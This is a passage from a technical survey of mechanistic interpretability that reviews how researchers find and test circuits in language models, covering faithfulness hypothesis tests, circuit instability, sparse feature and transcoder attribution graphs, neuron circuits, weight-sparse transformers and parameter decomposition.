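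Another reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations from the start. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because several may tie, and the researchers see little reason to dismiss an explanation just because it needs one more neuron. They find causal abstraction more promising, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving anything out. This would rule out a circuit that contains only one of an OR gate's two senders. It would therefore tend to favour larger circuits that include all the working routes, which would raise the reported share.

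Neither reply is sure to leave exactly one explanation. The researchers compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. They acknowledge that language models might behave differently from their tiny networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### Three hypothesis tests

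A perfect circuit would at least have statistically testable properties. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three of them into null hypotheses, which a statistical test assumes to be true until the data count strongly against them.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the intact model are about equally likely to do better on a random input. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
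- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remainder's score on an input is statistically independent of the intact model's score. The test shuffles one set of scores many times and checks whether the real pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than an irrelevant one would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its edges. The null hypothesis for each edge of the circuit is that removing it has a larger effect than this in more than 90% of comparisons. A single edge that clearly falls short is enough for the circuit to fail.

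They tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four from trained models. The last four were an induction circuit in a two-layer model, the docstring circuit, and two circuits in GPT-2 small, one for predicting names and one for predicting a year later than the one given.

| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | p-value for independence | Passes minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None, always equal | 1.000 | Yes |
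| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
| Name prediction | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Later year | 7% | 0.000 | No |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

The compiled circuits count as passing all three tests, although the equivalence test can't formally handle ties. All four circuits from trained models fail the equivalence test, and of these only the induction circuit passes the independence test. The paper's main table lists the docstring circuit as minimal, which contradicts an appendix result that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

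The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the rest passes. The remainder can fail the independence test even if it gets every answer wrong, as long as its score rises and falls with the model's. Both tests use the favourable claim as the null hypothesis, so a circuit can also pass because there are too few data to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

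The failures on minimality directly affect the share of parts, because the researchers could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about 20% of the name-prediction circuit, without making either noticeably less faithful.

Shi and colleagues also found that the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so even a very large random selection usually misses something essential. Under resample ablation, removing the circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. When the entire model is removed, every activation comes from another prompt, and the model gives its normal output for that prompt. When only the circuit is removed, the rest of the model still responds to the original prompt, and the mixture can produce an output further from the right answer. The size of the damage is therefore not a reliable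 measure of how much of the task a circuit performs.

### Another sample of prompts, another circuit

The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they happen to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as an average estimated from a sample. Patching gives the exact effect of an edge on one prompt, but researchers usually want its average effect over all prompts of that kind.

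For example, suppose an edge's effect averages 0.10 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the search keeps edges with estimated effects above 0.08, it will keep this one about 66% of the time, and two researchers using different prompts will disagree on whether to keep it about 45% of the time. A circuit with many such borderline edges will look quite different in each sample, even if the effect on each prompt is measured exactly.

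Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of circuits found by EAP and its variants in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They made 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and ran the search again on each. They also changed the wording of the prompts, the type of corruption and the way of averaging. Exact patching effects varied a lot between prompts of the same kind, and the gradient approximations added more variation. The resulting circuits were unstable under nearly every change. The researchers recommend routinely repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ.

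### Different edges, similar performance

An unstable set of edges is a more serious problem if the different sets compute different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. The researchers drew each prompt's words from one of four bands of word frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. For each model, they ran ACDC on three sets of prompts in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

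The overlap between two circuits here is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 55 have an overlap of 55/145, or 0.38.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
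| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Even so, the circuits worked about as well on each other's prompts as on their own.

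The usual tests would not have singled out one of these circuits either, so someone who had found just one could easily have thought there were no others. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing any one of the 75 circuits left an accuracy of at most 0.44%.

Keeping only the edges that all five conditions share is too strict. In the largest model, this core had only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. But in the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. A majority vote over several searches therefore gives a better estimate of what the task needs than a single search or a strict intersection. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

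To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

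The word bands show far less separation than this, but their circuits are not quite interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

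One of the paper's main arguments also has a gap. Adding each band's own edges to the shared core raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. The paper describes the added edges as found in a single condition and says elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing, yet 0.756 is the entire difference between the core and the full circuit. The additions may have included edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which one would expect to help on several bands anyway.

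The unit of evaluation changed the results much more than the word bands did. The shared core in Pythia-1.4B looks nearly perfect if the test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, but its accuracy is 0.85 lower if the test keeps only the selected edges. A circuit can therefore appear to need very few edges when the test actually kept many more.

The experiments don't show why so many edge sets work. The model may have several independent routes for copying, or ACDC may be choosing arbitrarily among edges that have little effect. Ablating several of the circuits at once could help distinguish these possibilities, as ablating the name movers together with their backups did in GPT-2 small.

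## Circuits of learned features and their error terms

The circuits described so far consist of the model's own parts, such as attention heads and neurons. These parts often have several unrelated functions, so knowing that one is in a circuit doesn't show which function contributes to the behaviour. Some researchers therefore train a second network to split activations into more specific pieces, called features, and build circuits from those. The features never reproduce the activations exactly, and the difference is called the error term. A circuit that includes error terms therefore has an unexplained part inside it, as well as the remainder outside.

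### What the features miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, one for each feature, and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, b is a constant vector and ε is the error term. Suppose x is (3.0, 1.0) and the features and the constant add up to (2.8, 1.3). The error is then (0.2, −0.3), and its squared length is 1.3% of the squared length of x.

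Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and few active features, and these aims conflict. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and the errors still made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Even a small error can matter if it contains information required for the task.

### Verb agreement with and without the errors

Marks and colleagues treat both features and error terms as nodes in the model's graph. At each token position, every SAE contributes its features and one error node. Features and errors add up to the original activations, so the full graph is still the original model. Marks and colleagues estimate each node's effect from gradients and keep the nodes whose effect is above a threshold, whether features or errors.

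"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its circuits on four kinds of subject–verb agreement, using mean ablation. It left the earliest layers intact because components there respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuits. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half.

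Part of this advantage comes from counting each error node as one node, the same as a neuron. A neuron is a single number, but an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512. A hypothetical circuit with 80 features and five error nodes has 85 nodes but keeps 80 + 5 × 512 = 2,640 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, so they also tested feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but also removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness the circuits could reach, probably because everything the model computes has to pass through the residual stream.

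The completeness test was the simpler of the two, which ablates the circuit and measures how well the rest of the model performs. Ablating only a few features eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds of them. The error terms therefore can't determine the verb by themselves, although the model depends on some of them.

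The circuits that people have interpreted in detail can be much less faithful. The two pathways for phrases like "The athlete that the managers like" come from a circuit of 86 nodes, which the researchers kept small enough to label by hand. Its faithfulness is 0.21, which means it recovers about a fifth of the model's performance, though the description of the pathways may still be correct.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier mostly learned to detect gender. The researchers inspected the 67 features in its circuit and ablated 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. Ablating 55 neurons raised it only to 75.5%, even though they used the balanced data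 to choose the neurons.

### Building a graph for one prompt

An SAE describes activations but not how an MLP block computes them. A transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input, so its features can replace the block's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

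"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" examines an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token, and its reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

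Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, they correct the replacement model's errors:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the scaling factors from layer normalisation.
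2. Calculate the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a fixed error term.
3. Calculate how much each token vector, active feature and error term contributes to every later feature and to the output logits.

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on this prompt, however poor the features are, because the errors add back whatever the features miss. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since the graph doesn't explain where the errors come from.

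### Replacement and completeness scores

The output always matches, so Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the influence on it comes from errors. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of the shares along it. If the matrix A contains these shares, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

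B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates the two scores based on these influences:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens along paths made up entirely of features.
- The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that come from features or tokens instead of errors. Each node's edges count in proportion to the node's influence on the output.

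Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from feature G. F gets all its input from a token. G gets 25% from the token and 75% from an error node. This gives three paths:

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → F → output | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Token → G → output | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Error → G → output | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 |

The replacement score is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, F a weight of 0.6 and G a weight of 0.4, so the score is

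(1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for the edge from G to the output, even though most of G's own input is unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

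Path length probably explains much of this difference. If 20% of each node's input comes from errors, a path traced back n steps has about a 0.8ⁿ chance of not reaching an error. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores, although the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

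Shorter paths can also make the graph less accurate. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders show a chain of seven steps between features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer. If the original model strengthens this information layer by layer, the merged version hides steps that the model takes, and the graph can get a better score for leaving them out.

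Full graphs are too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts. Researchers therefore remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors too. The table shows how this changes the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues simplify the graphs further for their published diagrams, which they deliberately do not score. These diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem.

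### How the scores differ from a sufficiency test

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* calls both scores sufficiency metrics, but calculating them involves no ablation. In the three-path example, suppose G is active only when its input is above 2, and it gets 1 from the token and 3 from the error. Ablating the error would switch G off, so the output would lose everything that comes through G and keep 60% of its input, although the replacement score is 70%.

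Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. Suppose one feature adds 5 to a logit, another subtracts 4 and an error adds 1. Removing the error would halve the total from 2 to 1, but the error is scored as only a tenth of the logit's input.

Another difference is that the attention patterns are frozen. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", without showing that an induction head would attend there because "Sally" followed "Aunt". The path separation for two-layer models had the same limitation. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph omits how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The scores don't penalise these gaps, because the frozen patterns aren't nodes.

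The graph describes the corrected replacement model, which could reach the original model's output by different steps. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also changed activations in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

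Tests of specific mechanisms usually produced the expected effects, but setting features to 0 often changed the output too little, and the researchers then had to set them to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. They also froze the attention patterns, so these tests couldn't reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

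### Replications and criticisms

Anthropic has released its tools for building attribution graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have jointly published replications and extensions (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues).

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on a task with a known circuit. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found interpretable features that respond to larger numbers and promote later years. But some behave differently from the neurons in the known circuit, which promote years after the given one and suppress earlier ones. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promotes numbers above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year,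 so it can promote 62 even when the war started in 1790. Another feature contributes only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Some of the difference may arise because Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, while the earlier work combined many.

Larger transcoders leave less error but can split a concept into very specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the replacement and completeness scores that the website Neuronpedia gives such groups count only influence through grouped features. These scores therefore aren't comparable with the full graph's scores of the same name.

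Errors can also hide the part of the computation that matters most. When a user sent Haiku a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the point where the model answered, but couldn't trace where those features came from.

Some mechanisms work by keeping a feature inactive. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. The graphs normally show only active features, so this suppression doesn't appear unless researchers know which inactive features to add.

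### Circuits of plain neurons

Researchers have also built attribution graphs from pieces of weight matrices and from the model's own neurons. Neurons need no error term because they are the actual units of the MLP block. Marks and colleagues found that neuron circuits were much larger than feature circuits, but in January 2026 Arora and colleagues showed that this result depended on what counts as a neuron and on the search method.

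An MLP block first calculates the activations of its neurons, then uses a matrix to mix them into an output for the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of the mixed output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is probably because the block's nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have distinct roles.

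They also changed how they estimate each neuron's importance. Their method, RelP, calculates

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where v is the neuron's activation, x is the original prompt, x′ is the same prompt with the subject's number changed, and m is the logit difference. They calculate the gradient ∂m/∂v in a linear version of the model, with the attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of the neurons' nonlinear function frozen.

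When the model multiplies two values, RelP halves the gradient so that it doesn't count their product twice. If the values are 2 and 3, each value times its gradient is 6, for a total of 12. Halving gives each a score of 3, so the total is 6, which matches the product. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the baseline gradient method.

Arora and colleagues use the linear version only to select the neurons. They then test the circuit by mean-ablating neurons in the original model, which is an ordinary sufficiency test. This search produced the near-perfect circuit for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. Circuits of SAE features were about as small, even though they could include error nodes. Tests with two Gemma 2 models also supported the comparison.

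The results show that some of the advantage of features over neurons in Pythia-70M came from a poor choice of neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues similarly criticize *Circuit Tracing* for comparing its features only with neurons whose weaker activations had been set to 0.

The 200 neurons only partly account for verb agreement. The test ablates only MLP neurons and lets the attention heads run normally, so the heads' contribution remains unexplained. A list of neurons also doesn't show how they are connected. The small circuit looks much less sparse if we count edges. In a separate test, the researchers started with 1,000 neurons and ranked the edges between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, whereas 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 edges among themselves.

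Researchers also have to interpret the neurons. For a prompt asking the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search found 257 high-scoring neurons, after the researchers had excluded 12 by hand. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer, as expected from their descriptions, but changing the "state" group did not. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

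These experiments support the roles of particular neurons, but they don't measure how much of the behaviour the 23 neurons reproduce on their own. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and the selected neurons can vary between inputs. In *ADAG* (2026), the same researchers automatically group and describe neurons, which makes large circuits easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of neurons the model uses.

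## Counting the weights a circuit uses

The verb-agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B contains less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons. But each of those neurons has thousands of weights, and the task may use only some of them. Counting weights would better measure how much of the model's capacity a circuit takes up. The weights a circuit uses are hard to count in an ordinary language model, because nearly every weight is nonzero and many probably serve several tasks at once. Researchers have tried to solve this by training new models in which most weights are zero, and by splitting the weights of a trained model into simpler pieces.

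### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

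In these circuits, a node is one neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value vector, or one residual-stream coordinate that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to one coordinate therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They found a circuit for each task as follows:

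1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node that is off keeps its average value over the training data.
2. Train the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty for every node that is on. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so the training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
3. Find the smallest number of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
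4. Adjust the scale and offset of the final logits. The researchers aren't sure whether this step is justified in general.

At any task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

Part of this difference may come from the counting method. The search removes nodes, not edges, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as part of the circuit, even if the task doesn't need it. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with a tenth as many nonzero weights has about ten. Gao and colleagues say removing edges directly would be better.

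The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Making them wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their performance and shrank their circuits, but the team still doesn't expect such models to match the strongest language models. Better hardware wouldn't make them as efficient as dense models. Because the nonzero weights are scattered, a chip has to route each one separately, and the extra wiring takes up space that a chip designed for dense matrices could use for computation.

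### Nine weights that close a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP block become active. One detects a quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

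The head's query is nearly constant, so an account of the circuit doesn't need to explain how the model computes it. Fixing the query at one value on all text raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them, or 22%. Counting every weight attached to these parts would make the circuit look more than four times as large. The other 32 edges presumably matter on other text. On the full training data, some nodes respond only to the concept the researchers assigned to them, but others also respond to other things.

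A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested was harder to isolate. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to require two closing brackets. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four edges. Its main parts have 283 edges in total, and the simplification leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that have another 1,217 edges.

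To get the circuit this small, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and scaled up two of the remaining signals to compensate. For example, a later attention layer amplifies the nesting signal. Deleting that layer's contribution raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a multiple of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007. This supports treating the layer as mostly redundant here, but the researchers warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. The four edges are enough to describe the algorithm, though the model uses more weights to run it.

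The description predicts mistakes. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets in its first 20 tokens, an average of 0.1. If the list grows to 80 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.025, and the second head may no longer detect the nesting. The complete model failed on long lists in this way, as did dense models of similar ability. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. Predicting these mistakes is better evidence for the mechanism than a high score on normal prompts, since the name-prediction circuits in GPT-2 small had high scores but missed most of the model's errors.

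### Why mean ablation, and what it leaves untested

Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs according to their meaning under a proposed explanation.

Activations with the same proposed meaning should be interchangeable. If a neuron detects whether a variable is a string, any value that means "yes" should work as well as any other. The researchers tested something close to this by allowing each node only two values. Many tasks still worked, but not all. Some interpretable nodes need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes no list, a flat list and a nested list.

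Nodes outside the circuit should also be replaceable with their values on any other input. Mean ablation is a weaker test because it uses only one replacement value for each node. The stronger test was much harder to pass in early experiments.

They give several reasons why they think mean ablation is good enough. Replacing activations with their averages can put the model in an unusual state, but this matters only if the circuit depends on nodes outside it. Even then, they expect the unusual state to hurt performance more often than help it, so the test should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. To check for missing information, they also ablated the circuits and left the rest of the model running. Performance collapsed, and ablating larger circuits did slightly more damage.

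The second reason is less convincing because the 26-head name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small scored much higher under mean ablation than under resampling.

The paper's stronger argument against patching between matched prompts is that patching can't detect computation the two prompts share. One task asks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the prompts in each pair use the same variable name but give the variable a different initial value. The model has to carry the name forward to find the right variable, but this step is the same in both prompts, so patching misses it. Mean ablation uses averages over all the training data, which removes the name, so the circuit has to supply it. Patching gave higher scores in early experiments, but its circuits left out parts like this one.

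### Sparse neurons instead of sparse weights

*Sparse Transformer* limits the number of active neurons but leaves the weights dense. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block. Only the eight most active neurons per block can contribute at any token. For the earlier prompt about hungry Jack, a circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95% of the probability the model gives to "eat". Some of these neurons respond to words in the prompt, one group represents a hungry character, and later ones promote "eat".

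Removing the 11 neurons leaves 20% of the original probability, so the rest of the model must have other ways to favour that word, even though the circuit looks almost complete in the sufficiency test. The attention heads may account for some of what remains, because the tests remove only MLP neurons.

The 11 neurons are about 0.03% of the model's 40,960. But each neuron reads from and writes to all 256 coordinates of the residual stream, so it has 512 weights, and the circuit has 5,632 weights in its neurons alone. The string-closing circuit has a similar number of nodes but uses only nine weights.

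The researchers also trained an ordinary, dense MLP to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each neuron in the dense version combined the functions of about 150 sparse neurons. If ordinary language models work similarly, removing a neuron usually removes parts of many mechanisms, so the weights have to be divided in some way other than by neuron.

### Splitting a trained matrix into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for simpler parts in the weights of a model that already exists. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as

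W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. For example, if v = (3, 1) and u = (1, 2), the input (1, 1) gives a dot product of 3 + 1 = 4, so the output is 4 × (1, 2) = (4, 8). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows mechanisms to overlap in superposition.

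The leftover Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix. Attribution graphs add the error terms in feature circuits back to keep the output correct, whereas here the model should work with or without Δ. Training also penalises the size of Δ.

For every token, a separate network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should not change the model's output, and 1 means that the subcomponent has to be kept. Researchers train the decomposition and this network together to reproduce the model's output while giving high importance to as few subcomponents as possible.

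A rank-one matrix doesn't necessarily do only one job. If two subcomponents write in the same direction, their sum is also rank-one:

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

The method could therefore combine two mechanisms in one subcomponent, which would lower the count. To discourage this, Bushnaq and colleagues penalise subcomponents that are important on many tokens. A subcomponent that matters on half of the tokens is penalised more than two that each matter on a quarter of them are together. They still found signs that some subcomponents take part in two unrelated computations.

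### Why every combination has to work

The subcomponents with an importance of 0 should be removable in any combination. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is its importance and r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, its strength can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary sufficiency test could leave both out. But removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both are important under the stricter rule.

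The rule also prevents a decomposition from working like a lookup table. For each training text, one could invent a piece that produces the right output and mark it as important only on that text. The result would look perfect with all the other pieces off, but the pieces would not explain how the model works. The rule allows the other pieces to be partly or fully on, so they interfere with the output and the scheme fails.

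If a decomposition meets this requirement, the subcomponents needed for one text will still work when those needed for another are added, so the combined set should reproduce the model's output on both. Ordinary circuits may not combine this way, because adding the parts of a second circuit can disrupt the first.

Nobody can test every combination, so training uses two kinds of samples. Stochastic masks choose the values of r at random, which mainly checks average cases and can easily miss a rare but very harmful combination. Adversarial masks use gradients to search for the values that damage the output most. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search, they found decompositions that looked good on average but could do worse than random guessing under the worst masks.

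The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on two earlier methods from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network into components that are each as large as the whole network, then, for each input, uses the few with the most influence. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced rank-one subcomponents, learned importance values and random masks, which reduced the compute required.

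### A toy induction circuit with 16 pieces

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLP blocks. Every sequence contains a special token twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first occurrence, which requires an induction circuit.

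SPD found one subcomponent in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices, and one each in the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's value matrix had 11. Most were active only at the positions where the induction circuit needs them.

Christensen and Smith think the value matrix needs more pieces because it has to carry the information about which of 128 tokens to predict. About five of its 11 pieces were active on an average sequence. Finding the right position takes only one query piece and one key piece, since every sequence uses the same special token.

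The 16 pieces reproduce the model's predictions almost perfectly, but they don't closely reproduce its first-layer attention. The divergence between the original and decomposed attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The first-layer figure is probably higher because the prediction depends on that layer's attention at only one position, so the pieces can reproduce the prediction without preserving the attention elsewhere. SPD also trains without adversarial masks, and according to Bushnaq and colleagues, no study that used it had tested the results against adversarial ablation. The true circuit may therefore need more than 16 pieces.

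Christensen and Smith decomposed the weights of GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. But a head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to all available positions and can move information, so they don't compare the size with that of circuits from pruning methods.

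### About 205 pieces per token

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. The rest are in the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, which they did not decompose.

They call a subcomponent alive if its average importance is above one in a million.

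| Layer | Subcomponents | Alive | Used per token | Share of those alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Whole model | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

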